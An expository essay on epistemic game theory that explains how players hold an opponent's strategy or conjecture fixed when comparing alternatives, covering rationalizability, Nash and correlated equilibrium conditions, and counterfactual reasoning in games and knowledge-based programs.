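# Beliefs that hold an opponent's strategy fixed, and how they are used to evaluate alternative strategies

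## What does it mean to have a belief about another player's strategy?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on both her own choices and those of others. Epistemic game theory is the branch that explains the participants' choices by what they know and believe about the situation and one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), it took shape in the 1980s in response to a programme that tried to identify the right solution of a game by adding conditions to Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best she has against the others'. The epistemic approach starts instead from a single player, who must make a decision while uncertain about what another person will choose. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the entry,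 treated other agents' acts in the same way as chance events and natural disasters, as facts about an uncertain world that one has degrees of belief about.

To evaluate her strategy, a player must compare it with others she might have played, and for each strategy she needs a belief about what the opponent does. The usual definitions do not change this belief when her own strategy varies. People call this holding the opponent's strategy fixed, but the phrase covers several different assumptions, and we need some vocabulary to tell them apart.

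### Games and strategies

A game in strategic form consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns her a number for every combination of strategies. She prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, uses these payoffs, with Player 1's number first in each cell:

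| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1: D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0.

The players choose simultaneously, meaning that each chooses without having learnt anything about the other's choice. Player 2 may still choose an hour after Player 1.

A strategy is a complete plan, with an instruction for every situation the player could face in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player moves once without knowing the other's move, so a strategy is just C (cooperate) or D (defect). If Player 2 instead sees Player 1's move before making his own, he has four strategies: cooperate whatever she does, defect whatever she does, copy her, or do the opposite. Player 1 still has two. Each of Player 2's strategies contains an instruction that he will never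 carry out. For example, if he plans to copy Player 1 and she defects, he never uses his instruction to answer cooperation with cooperation, but it is still part of his strategy. Pacuit and Roy, in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, call such a plan a global strategy, which the player chooses at a planning stage before anyone has moved.

### Conjectures and best responses

Player 1 is often unsure what Player 2 will do. Her conjecture is her probability distribution over his strategies, for instance 0.7 on C and 0.3 on D. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) adopt the view that each player chooses a definite action, and that the probabilities in a mixed strategy are the other players' conjectures, which measure how unsure they are about that action. Traditionally, a mixed strategy is a deliberate randomization, as when a player tosses a coin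 to keep the other from predicting her. On Aumann and Brandenburger's view, Player 1 can give probability one half to C even if she thinks Player 2 has already made up his mind.

With three or more players, a conjecture is a belief about combinations of the others' strategies, and a player's beliefs about each opponent separately may not determine his best choice. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. A third player, Matt, can take a sure payoff of 2 or a gamble that pays 3 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Matt thinks each of them is equally likely to choose heads or tails. If he also thought their choices were independent, the gamble's expected payoff would be 1.5 and he would take the sure 2. But he believes their choices match with probability 3/4, so the gamble's expected payoff is 2.25 and he takes it.

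Given a conjecture, a player can calculate the expected payoff of each of her strategies by multiplying the probability of each opponent strategy by her payoff against it, then adding the results. A strategy is a best response to a conjecture if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff under that conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a coordination game in which Ann chooses u or d and Bob chooses l or r. Both get 3 if they choose u and l, 1 if they choose d and r, and nothing otherwise. If Ann assigns l and r a probability of 1/2 each, her expected payoff is 3/2 from u and 1/2 from d, so u is her best response. If she assigns l a probability of only 1/6, her expected payoff is 1/2 from u and 5/6 from d, so d is her best response.

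In most of this literature, a player is rational if her choice is a best response to the conjecture she actually has. This definition does not require the conjecture itself to be reasonable. Bonanno illustrates this with the followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping, some of whom gave up their jobs and sold their homes because they expected the Rapture on May 21, 2011. They acted rationally by this definition, so anyone who wants to call them irrational has to find fault with their beliefs.

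### Types and models

Ann's choice depends on what she expects of Bob, and Bob's depends on what he expects of Ann, so each of them has reason to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and then about the other's beliefs about those. In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi found a compact way to write this regress down. He gave each player a type. A type is a label for a whole system of beliefs: it comes with a probability distribution over the other players' strategies and types. Since those types come with distributions of their own, a single label is enough to generate beliefs about beliefs to any depth. (Usage varies. For Aumann and Brandenburger a type also fixes the player's action and her payoff function.)

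An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using the same coordination game, shows why types are useful. Ann has one type and Bob has two. The confident Bob is certain that Ann will play u, while the doubtful Bob gives u a probability of only 0.2. Ann gives probability 0.5 to a confident Bob who plays l, 0.4 to a doubtful Bob who plays l, and 0.1 to a doubtful Bob who plays r. Her conjecture is therefore 0.9 on l and 0.1 on r, and u is her best response, with an expected payoff of 2.7 against 0.1 for d. But the doubtful Bob expects 0.6 from l and 0.8 from r, so playing l is irrational given his beliefs. Ann therefore gives probability 0.4 to Bob's making an irrational choice. We could not work this out from her separate beliefs about Bob's choice and about his beliefs, because we need to know how likely she thinks each combination of the two is.

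The other common format is a model of a game. Bonanno defines it with three ingredients: a set of states; for each player i, a function σᵢ that assigns to every state ω the strategy σᵢ(ω) that i plays there; and for each player i and state ω, a set Bᵢ(ω) of the states that i considers possible at ω. Player i believes a proposition at ω if it is true at every state in Bᵢ(ω). Two states, α and β, are enough for a model of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player is wrong about the other:

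| State | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Player 1 considers possible | Player 2 considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | D | D | only β | only α |
| β | D | C | only β | only β |

Suppose that α is the actual state, where both players defect and each gets 1. Player 1, however, considers only β possible. Player 2 cooperates at β, so she is certain that he cooperates and expects a payoff of 3. Player 2's beliefs at α are correct. He believes that she defects and that she believes he cooperates.

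Both players are sure of their own moves, meaning that each makes the same choice at every state they consider possible as at the actual state. This is a standard assumption. The model describes the point when the players have decided but have not yet learnt what the others decided. Aumann and Brandenburger consider it almost tautologous that people know their own conscious choices. Pacuit and Roy use Stalnaker's terms to distinguish "active knowledge" of one's own strategy from "passive knowledge" of everyone else's, and a conjecture belongs in the passive category.

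In state β, Player 2 cooperates although he is certain that Player 1 defects, which earns him 0 when defecting would have earned him 1. So at α, Player 1 is wrong about Player 2's move and, on the usual definition, also believes him to be irrational. Nothing in the definition of a model rules this out. Aumann and Brandenburger compare their own version of such a structure to a computer's disk operating system, because it organizes the description of what players do and believe without prescribing anything. They respond similarly to the worry that players have no freedom if the state already includes their actions. A player may do whatever he likes, but if he does something else, the state is a different one.

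### Belief, knowledge and common belief

When conjectures are probabilities, "believes" in this literature usually means "gives probability one to". Such a belief can be false. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, distinguish belief from knowledge on this basis, since one can know only what is true. Their example is a person who believes that the earth is flat at a state where it is not. Player 1 also has a false belief at α, and she cannot discover this by introspection because, on the standard assumptions about rational belief, a person always believes that her own beliefs are correct.

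To represent both attitudes together, theorists give each player a second, possibly larger set of states, containing every state that her information does not exclude. She knows whatever is true throughout this set. Suppose that Player 1's information leaves both α and β open. At α she is wrongly certain that Player 2 cooperates, and she gives α itself probability zero. At β the same belief is true, but she still does not know it, because α remains open there too. Being certain of an opponent's strategy is therefore weaker than knowing it. Some authors use the words differently. Aumann and Brandenburger use "know" to mean "ascribe probability 1 to", and they note that this makes their theorems stronger, since absolute certainty would be a more demanding premise.

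A proposition is common belief if everybody believes it, everybody believes that everybody believes it, and so on without end. Common knowledge has the same definition with knowledge in place of belief. In the model above, it is common belief at α that Player 1 defects, because she defects at both states and no chain of who considers what possible leads anywhere else. At β it is common belief that Player 2 cooperates, because both players consider only β possible there. Player 1 also considers only β possible at α, so she believes at α that his cooperation is common belief between them. She is wrong, because he defects at α. Battigalli and Bonanno give an example with the same structure, about someone who thinks that Harsanyi spells his name "Harsaniy" and that she and Harsanyi commonly believe this. A player who is wrong about her opponent's strategy can therefore also be wrong about what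 the two of them commonly believe.

Players can be right about each other with much less than common belief. Aumann and Brandenburger describe a state at which Rowena and Colin are both rational and each is certain, correctly, of the other's action, though Rowena does not know that Colin is certain of hers. Their actions form a Nash equilibrium because each is a best response to the other.

### Four things that "fixed" can mean

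Using these terms, we can distinguish four assumptions that go by the same phrase. The examples are all variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Assumption | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence condition | A player's conjecture is the same whichever of her own strategies she considers | Player 1 gives probability one half to C, both when she considers cooperating and when she considers defecting |
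| Point belief | The conjecture gives probability one to a single strategy | Player 1 is certain that Player 2 defects |
| Complete plan | The opponent's strategy settles his moves even in situations that never arise | Player 2 would answer cooperation with cooperation, but Player 1 defects |
| Stationarity | The opponent's strategy does not change over time or in response to one's learning | Player 1 assumes that Player 2 follows the same rule in round 100 as in round 1 |

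The independence condition and point belief are the easiest to confuse, because simple illustrations tend to have both. A player who is unsure what her opponent will do can satisfy the independence condition without having a point belief. Suppose Player 1 gives probability one half to C and one half to D, whichever strategy she considers for herself. Cooperating is then worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 to her, and defecting is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. She has compared her two strategies while holding her conjecture constant, but she doesn't believe that Player 2 is playing any particular strategy. Ann, with her even odds on l and r, was in the same situation. Bonanno words his version of the condition to allow a player to consider several of the opponent's strategies possible.

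A point belief does not guarantee independence either. Bonanno considers a Player 1 who believes that Player 2 will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She has decided to cooperate and is certain that he cooperates too, which is a point belief. When she supposes that she defects, she is just as certain that he defects. She therefore compares a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1 and is content to cooperate. Theorists disagree about whether anyone can reasonably believe this when each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, but her beliefs contain no contradiction.

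In the version of the game where Player 2 sees Player 1's move first, if she is certain that he will copy it, she expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, the same figures as before. But this time she satisfies the independence condition, because whichever move she considers, she gives probability one to the same strategy, "copy her", even though the move it produces varies with hers. She cannot describe him this way in the simultaneous game, where he has nothing to copy and his only strategies are C and D. Whether a player holds her opponent's strategy fixed therefore depends on what counts as a strategy in the game, which depends on what the opponent can observe. Because a strategy is a complete plan, she also needs some belief about what he would do in situations that do not arise (off-path situations), although she will never see him act in them.

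Stationarity is the only one of these assumptions that concerns time. It holds the opponent's strategy fixed across rounds but lets the player's conjecture about that strategy change. Suppose that the two play a hundred rounds, and that Player 1 raises her probability for C from 0.5 to 0.9 after watching Player 2 cooperate ten times. She may do so because she thinks he is following one unchanging rule and she is slowly learning about it. A player who thinks instead that her opponent is drifting towards defection gives up stationarity. She can still satisfy the independence condition if, in each round, she uses the same conjecture to evaluate both of her available moves.

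The strength of the stationarity assumption depends on what counts as one game. If all hundred rounds count as one game, a strategy is a plan for the whole hundred, with a response to everything Player 1 might do. An opponent who cooperates for fifty rounds and then turns hostile may have been following one such plan from the start, so his change of behaviour is no sign that his strategy changed. Stationarity becomes a substantial assumption when the strategy covers a single round, or a single game out of many, and the player supposes that it will be the same next time.

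## How does holding the opponent's strategy fixed let a player compare alternatives?

Suppose Player 1 has settled on a strategy and wants to know whether another would serve her better. In the standard test of rationality, she uses the same conjecture to calculate what she would expect from each. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, write the traditional form of the test as an inequality, which in our terms is

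u(s, μ) ≥ u(s′, μ) for every alternative strategy s′.

Here s is the strategy she plays, μ is her conjecture, and u is her expected payoff. Using the same μ on both sides expresses the independence condition.

### The test in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose Player 1 thinks Player 2 will cooperate with probability p. If she cooperates, she gets 2 when he cooperates and 0 when he defects, so she expects 2p. If she defects, she gets 3 when he cooperates and 1 when he defects, so she expects 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so she can choose without settling on a value for p.

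Battigalli and Bonanno use a version of the test that makes it easier to see why p drops out. For each strategy of the opponent, they subtract what s′ would earn against it from what s would earn, multiply the difference by the probability of that strategy, and add up the results. The strategy s passes if this sum is at least zero for every s′. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 − 0 = 1 more against a defector, so the sum is 1 for any p.

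This comparison works only because Player 1 uses the same probabilities for her opponent's moves when she evaluates each strategy. Suppose instead that she gave her opponent's cooperation probability p when she considered cooperating and q when she considered defecting. She would then compare expected payoffs of 2p and 1 + 2q, and cooperating would have the higher payoff whenever p exceeded q by more than one half. If she is sure that her opponent will match her move, perhaps because they think alike, p is 1 and q is 0.

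At state α of the last section's model, Player 1 wrongly expects 3 from defecting. She still passes the test, as she would expect only 2 from cooperating. (She takes the 2 from the payoff table, because the model has no state at which she cooperates.)

### Strategies that no conjecture supports

One strategy strictly dominates another if it has a higher payoff against every strategy the opponent could choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating. A strictly dominated strategy cannot maximize expected payoff under any conjecture, because the dominating strategy has a higher payoff in every case, however the conjecture weights those cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, learning more about the opponent doesn't change this. If Player 1 rules out some of the opponent's strategies, the dominating strategy still does better against all those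 that remain.

The converse also holds, but only if we count mixed strategies among the alternatives. Suppose Player 2 can go left or right, and Player 1 can bet on either move or take a safe option. A bet pays 3 if it is correct and nothing otherwise, while the safe option always pays 1. Player 1 must give at least one of Player 2's moves a probability of one half or more, and she then expects at least 1.5 from betting on that move, so no conjecture makes the safe option her best response. Neither bet dominates the safe option on its own, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them strictly dominates it, because she then expects 1.5 whichever way he goes.

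A strategy is not a best response to any conjecture exactly when some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, strictly dominates it. The encyclopedia's proof for two players uses an auxiliary game in which Player 1's payoff is her gain from switching away from the original strategy, and Player 2 tries to minimize that gain. If she has a better strategy for every conjecture, then by von Neumann's minimax theorem she has a single mixed strategy that does better than the original against everything Player 2 could do.

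### What follows from common belief in rationality

If a player can discard some strategies whatever she believes, an opponent who thinks she is rational can discard them too when he forms his conjecture about her. The encyclopedia works through this example:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: centre | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
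| Player 1: bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Player 1 can rationally choose bottom if she gives centre and right probability one half each, because she then expects 2 from bottom, 2 from middle and 0.5 from top. But right gives Player 2 a payoff of 0 whatever she does, and left always gives him a positive payoff, so right is not a best response to any conjecture he could hold. If Player 1 believes that he is rational, she gives right probability zero, and she then expects 0 from bottom and at least 1 from each of top and middle. If Player 2 believes that she is rational and that she believes he is, he gives bottom probability zero. No more strategies can be ruled out this way, because top and left are best responses to each other, and so are middle and centre.

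Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce published this idea in separate papers in 1984. In each round, we delete every strategy that is not a best response to any conjecture about the strategies still left. They called a strategy rationalizable if it survives every round. Battigalli and Bonanno note that Bernheim and Pearce considered only conjectures that treat several opponents' choices as independent, whereas the definition now in use also allows correlated ones, like Matt's belief about Rowena and Colin.

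Each round of deletion relies on one more layer of belief about beliefs. The encyclopedia describes a type of Player 2 who thinks he is equally likely to face either of two types of Player 1. One plays top and thinks left and centre are equally likely, and the other plays bottom and thinks centre and right are equally likely. Both choose best responses, so he believes she is rational. But the type who plays bottom thinks he will choose right with probability one half, which no rational Player 2 would do. He therefore doesn't believe that she believes he is rational, and common belief in rationality fails at that layer. His own choice, left, is still rationalizable, because another type of Player 2 can choose left with beliefs that satisfy common belief in rationality.

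Battigalli and Bonanno credit Tan and Werlang (1988) with the first explicit proof that rationalizability captures common belief in rationality, though they find the result already implicit in Brandenburger and Dekel (1987). Under this result, players choose rationalizable strategies at any state of any model where they are rational and commonly believe that they are. Conversely, every game has a model in which each combination of rationalizable strategies is played at some state where the players are rational and commonly believe it.

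The second half needs the words "some model" because a particular model may leave out the beliefs that would justify a strategy. For example, a model of the game above could have a single state, at which Player 1 plays top, Player 2 plays centre, and both are certain of this. Both strategies survive the deletions and so are rationalizable, but Player 1 is not rational in this model, because she gets 1 from top and knows that middle would give her 3.

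Halpern and Pass point out that the result also assumes Player 1 believes that Player 2 is rational and that he would still be rational if she switched strategies. They show that common belief of this stronger kind leads to exactly the rationalizable strategies, provided that the others' strategies and beliefs stay the same after the switch. So the assumption that the others' strategies stay fixed is part of a player's beliefs about the others as well as her comparison of her own strategies.

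Common belief in rationality does not make anyone's conjecture correct. Suppose Player 1 plays top because she is certain that Player 2 will play left, and she thinks they commonly believe that they will play top and left. Player 2 plays centre because he is certain that Player 1 will play middle, and he thinks they commonly believe that they will play middle and centre. Both are rational, and they commonly believe that they are. They play top and centre and get 1 each, though each expected 3.

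Stalnaker asked what changes if we rule out false beliefs. Suppose Player 1 can stay out and get 1 for certain, or enter and get 1 if Player 2 goes left and 0 if he goes right. Player 2 gets the same payoff whatever happens. Entering is rational only if she is certain that he will go left, so if she rationally enters and he goes right, she has a false belief. Rationalizability allows this outcome, but it can't occur if no player has a false belief and both this and the players' rationality are common belief. Player 1 can still enter, but only if Player 2 goes left, so the stronger assumption rules out combinations of strategies rather than individual strategies. In one of Battigalli and Bonanno's examples, every combination is rationalizable, but only four are possible under the stronger assumption.

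### When do conjectures form a Nash equilibrium?

Even without false beliefs, players may be too uncertain about each other to reach a Nash equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger worked out what players need to know to reach one, where to "know" something means to give it probability one. Their simplest condition generalizes the case of Rowena and Colin in the last section. If each player is rational, knows her own payoff function and correctly knows which strategies the others have chosen, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

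Their main result for two players is that if both players know the two payoff functions, that both of them are rational, and both conjectures, then the conjectures, read as mixed strategies, form a Nash equilibrium. To see why, take any action that Colin thinks Rowena might choose. He is certain of her rationality, her payoffs and her conjecture, so this action must be a best response to her conjecture. The same goes for any action that she thinks he might choose. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other conjecture, as a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies requires.

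Ann and Bob's coordination game shows how restrictive this condition is. Each gets 3 if they play u and l, 1 if they play d and r, and nothing otherwise. If Ann gives l probability x, she expects 3x from u and 1 − x from d, so u is better when x is above 1/4. Suppose x is 1/2 and Bob knows it. He can then be certain that she will play u, which makes l his only best response. If Ann knows all this, she can't still give l a probability of only 1/2. Only three pairs of conjectures meet the condition: Ann is certain of l and Bob of u, Ann is certain of r and Bob of d, or Ann gives l probability 1/4 and Bob gives u probability 1/4. In the third case the conjectures are in equilibrium, but both players are indifferent between their options, so Ann may play u while Bob plays r, which gives both nothing and is not an equilibrium.

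This theorem also requires correct beliefs, but about conjectures, payoffs and rationality rather than strategies. "Know" in this sense doesn't by definition rule out error, but Aumann and Brandenburger prove that the players can't be wrong about each other's conjectures. Each player is right about her own conjecture, so if both are certain that the conjectures are a particular pair, each is right about her own half, and the pair is the real one. The same reasoning covers payoffs and rationality. But a player may still be wrong about the other's strategy. In the game of entering or staying out, suppose Player 1 enters because she is certain that Player 2 goes left, he is certain that she enters, and each knows the other's conjecture. Player 2 is indifferent, so he can rationally go right. All the conditions hold and the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, yet she is mistaken about his move.

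It may seem odd that a player could know another's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her, though they don't want to make too much of it. Their conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary, because players can reach one by chance while knowing nothing about each other. Still, the theorem fails if any of the conditions is dropped. For example, it isn't enough for the players to be rational if they don't know this about each other.

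With three or more players we need stronger conditions. Rowena and Colin may disagree about Matt, which leaves it unclear whose conjecture should stand for his strategy. Even if they agree, the conjectures may not form a Nash equilibrium, as the rest of Matt's example shows. Rowena wins 1 if her choice matches Colin's, and Colin wins 1 if it doesn't. Everyone thinks Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails. Matt also believes that their choices match with probability 3/4, so he takes the gamble, and the others expect him to. All three players are rational, and their conjectures about each individual player agree. But these conjectures are not a Nash equilibrium, because in an equilibrium Rowena and Colin would randomize independently, and Matt would then take the sure 2.

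Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for this case adds two conditions. The players' conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior. A common prior means that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. As before, the players must also have mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality. Under these conditions, everyone has the same conjecture about each player, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

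The proof rules out Matt's belief by assuming a common prior and common knowledge of the players' conjectures. Matt then has the same conjecture whichever action he takes, so his action carries no information about the other two players' actions. The same is true of Rowena and Colin. The three actions must therefore be independent, so if Rowena and Colin each choose heads half the time, their choices match with probability 1/2, not 3/4 as Matt believes.

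This requires more constancy than the independence condition, under which Player 1 could have had a different conjecture if she had learnt something different.

### A fixed conjecture can depend on private information

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives an example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or hold course:

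| | Player 2: yield | Player 2: hold |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1: hold | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a chance device picks each of the first three outcomes with probability 1/3 and never picks the collision. It sends each player only her own part of the outcome, "yield" or "hold". The players know how the device works but are free to ignore its messages.

If Player 1 receives "yield", two of the three outcomes fit this message. They are equally likely, so she thinks Player 2 has received "yield" or "hold" with probability ½ each. If he obeys, yielding is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 to her and holding is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5, so she yields. If she receives "hold", she can be sure Player 2 has received "yield". If he obeys, holding earns her 7 and yielding earns her 6, so she holds. Since the game is symmetric, Player 2 also does best to obey.

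Her conjecture thus depends on her message but not on which of her strategies she considers. She would be wrong to reason that, because a player who holds can count on the other to yield, she could do the same if she held. Holding would then seem to be worth 7, and she would disobey. But holding is worth 7 only to a player who has received "hold", and she hasn't. She would also be wrong to ignore her message. Before any messages arrive, the probability that Player 2 yields is 2/3, and against that conjecture yielding and holding are both worth 4⅔.

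Aumann calls an arrangement like this a correlated equilibrium: nobody can gain by departing from her suggested action as long as the others follow theirs. For two players, let p(j, k) be the probability that the device suggests j to Player 1 and k to Player 2, and let h(j, k) be her payoff. For every suggestion j and every alternative q, the sum over k of

[h(j, k) − h(q, k)] × p(j, k)

must be at least zero, and a matching condition must hold for Player 2. When Player 1 considers switching to q, her payoffs change, but the probabilities are still those that go with the suggestion j. In Chicken, the sum for a player who receives "yield" is (6 − 7) × ⅓ + (2 − 0) × ⅓ = ⅓. Dividing by 2/3, the probability of receiving that message, gives the difference between 4 and 3.5.

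On average the players get 5 each. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two, one player holds and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 2. In the third, each yields with probability 2/3 and expects 4⅔. The players could not get 5 each by tossing coins to decide which Nash equilibrium to play, since the payoffs in these equilibria add up to at most 9⅓. No such device can get players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who receives the message "cooperate" gains 1 by defecting, whatever she infers about the other's message.

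Aumann's main theorem is that the device is unnecessary. In any model where the players have a common prior and each is rational at every state, meaning that her choice is a best response given her information there, the probability distribution over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium. A player's information can be anything that bears on what the others will do.

This theorem depends heavily on the common prior, an assumption that *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) calls controversial. Aumann defends it by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He also shows how little can be concluded without it. In one of his examples, whatever one player wins the other loses, and careful play would give the first player 1. The players instead choose strategies for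 which the first wins 9 from the second if their choices match and loses 9 if they do not. The first player thinks a match has probability 2/3 and the second thinks it has probability 1/3, so each expects to win 3 from the other, and both are maximizing given their beliefs.

Battigalli and Bonanno report a different objection to the common prior assumption, from Gul, Lipman, and Dekel and Gul. In Chicken we can say what the common prior is because both players had the same information before the messages arrived. But when a model's states only describe what the players now believe about each other, there may never have been a time when they had the same information, and it is unclear what a prior over those states would mean. Battigalli and Bonanno also describe later work that tries to answer the objection by restating the assumption in terms of the players' actual beliefs.

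Aumann counts a player's own choice as part of the information from which she works out what the others will probably do, which raises the question of how her choice could be evidence about theirs. He replies that her conjecture comes from the information that led her to make the choice. Her choice matters mainly to the others, who have to estimate what she will do and know that she is maximizing. In Chicken, Player 1 thinks that Player 2 is as likely to hold as to yield because she received the message "yield". If she holds anyway, her message is the same, so the probability that he holds is still one half.

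## Why can a model of a game fail to say what an alternative would yield?

At state α of the two-state model, Player 1 defects, wrongly expecting Player 2 to cooperate. To find out what she would have got by cooperating, she looks in the payoff table and finds a 2 in the cell where both players cooperate. But the table doesn't show whether she would have ended up in that cell, and neither does the model, since she defects at both of its states. We could add states where she cooperates, but Player 2 might cooperate at one and defect at another, and we would still need to know which would have come about if she had cooperated.

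### Certainty about one's own choice

The difficulty arises because, in the framework that Aumann set up in 1987, a state includes every player's choice and each player is certain of her own. Suppose Player 1 has decided to defect. She assigns probability 0.7 to the state where she defects and Player 2 cooperates, 0.3 to the state where both defect, and zero to both states where she cooperates. To find the probability that Player 2 cooperates if she does, the usual rule divides the probability that both cooperate by the probability that she cooperates. Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

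A player could use her beliefs from an earlier time, when she had not yet ruled out the alternative, but this can give the wrong answer. In Chicken, before any messages arrive, Player 2 is certain to yield given that Player 1 holds. Player 1 can't infer from this what would happen if she held after receiving "yield".

The "if" of elementary logic doesn't help either, because a material conditional, "if P then Q", is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Player 1 is certain that she does not cooperate, so she is also certain that if she cooperates she gets 2, that if she cooperates she gets nothing, and that if she cooperates she gets a million. If a choice were rational only when no true conditional of this kind gave an alternative a higher payoff, no choice would ever be rational.

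Aumann's test avoids this problem by using only the states that the player considers possible. The calculation, which also appears in the proof of his theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, changes her strategy and holds everyone else's fixed. It always gives an answer, but that answer is correct only if the others would have done the same had she switched. Hyun Song Shin, whom Bonanno quotes, wrote that when game theorists don't mention counterfactuals, "the assumptions are buried implicitly in the discussion".

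### An instruction that nobody can follow

Computer scientists had the same difficulty with knowledge-based programs, whose instructions depend on what an agent knows, such as "if you know that x is 0, add 1 to y". Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, consider a sender who wants to get a bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver. Suppose that every message arrives after exactly five rounds. She sends the bit ten times if she repeats it until she gets an acknowledgement, and five times if she repeats it until she knows that the receiver has it. But one message is enough, so it seems she should stop once she knows that the receiver will eventually get the bit.

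No sender can follow this instruction, because an agent in this framework knows her own program. If the sender is going to send the bit in the first round, she knows it will arrive, so she should not send it. If she is never going to send it, she knows it will never arrive, so she should send it. Halpern and Moses report that this program was in a draft of a book they wrote with two colleagues, and that it took them several months to see the problem.

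The sender needs to know whether the bit would arrive even if she sent nothing more. A material conditional doesn't express this. Whenever she sends the bit, "I send nothing now" is false, so she knows that the conditional "if I send nothing now, the bit will arrive" is true, and the instruction is again not to send it. If she never sends it, she knows the conditional is false, and the instruction is to send it.

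Halpern and Moses therefore use counterfactuals, as analysed by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. "If P were true, Q would be true" holds when, among the situations where P is true, Q is true in those most like the actual one. Suppose a match is both wet and defective. The material conditional "if it is dry, it lights" is true because the match is wet. To assess the counterfactual, we imagine the match dry but otherwise unchanged. It is still defective, so it doesn't light. A sender who has sent the bit once can likewise imagine sending nothing more. The message already on its way would still arrive, so she stops after one message.

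For this to work, the model must include situations where the sender departs from her program. Halpern and Moses add every possible course of events, including those the program would never produce. The agents then no longer know that everyone follows the program, because someone departs from it in some of the added situations. So Halpern and Moses rank the courses of events by plausibility, with those that follow the program first. An agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones that fit her information. These beliefs are true as long as everyone follows the program, but an agent can still consider what would happen if she departed from it.

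Halpern and Moses, in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, apply this method to games. Their program instructs a player to use strategy s if she believes that she is about to use it and that using any other strategy s′ would not raise her expected payoff. They define the closest situation in which she uses s′ as the one where everyone else's strategy stays the same. They again include enough situations in the model to ensure that this one exists.

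This program covers three of the solutions from the last section. Players who follow it play a Nash equilibrium if they have a common prior under which their strategies are statistically independent, and a correlated equilibrium if they have a common prior without this independence. If their priors may differ, they play rationalizable strategies. The players evaluate a switch in the same way in all three cases; only their beliefs differ.

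### Which state is the closest?

Theorists use a selection function to specify which situation is closest. This function f takes a state ω and a proposition E and returns f(ω, E), the states where E is true that are closest to ω. Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one such state, while Lewis allowed several. The formal definition does not specify what makes one state closer than another.

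In one of Bonanno's examples, Player 1 chooses top or bottom and Player 2 chooses left or right. Top and left give them 2 and 3, bottom and right give them 3 and 2, and the other combinations give both 0. Player 1 plays top because she is certain that Player 2 will play left. In the closest state where she plays bottom, either her rationality or her belief about him must change, and logic doesn't determine which. If her belief stays the same, she expects 0 from bottom when top would give her 2, so she is no longer rational. If she remains rational, she must think that he might play right.

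Bonanno makes the same point with a joke from a comic strip. A father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because many of his friends are sensible and afraid of heights, and it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that they all went mad at once.

Whether a player's choice is rational depends on what she believes would happen, which may differ from what would actually happen. Suppose Ann wants hot water and someone has swapped the labels on the taps without her knowing. The tap marked "cold" would give her hot water, but it is still rational for her to turn the one marked "hot". Bonanno describes two ways to represent beliefs about what would happen, each with its own version of the independence condition.

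The first way is to give each player her own selection function. The set fᵢ(ω, E) contains the states that player i would consider possible at ω if she supposed that E was true. Let [x] be the set of states where she plays x. The independence condition then requires, for every strategy x she has, that

{σ₋ᵢ(ω′) : ω′ ∈ fᵢ(ω, [x])} = {σ₋ᵢ(ω′) : ω′ ∈ Bᵢ(ω)}.

The left side lists what she thinks the others might be doing when she supposes that she plays x, and the right side lists what she actually thinks they might be doing. The player from the first section who expected her opponent to match her move violates this condition. Bonanno represents her with two states, one where both players cooperate and one where both defect. She considers only the first state possible, but when she supposes that she defects, she considers only the second possible. So the left side is {D} and the right side is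 {C}. She could not satisfy the condition in this model, because it has no state where she defects and he cooperates.

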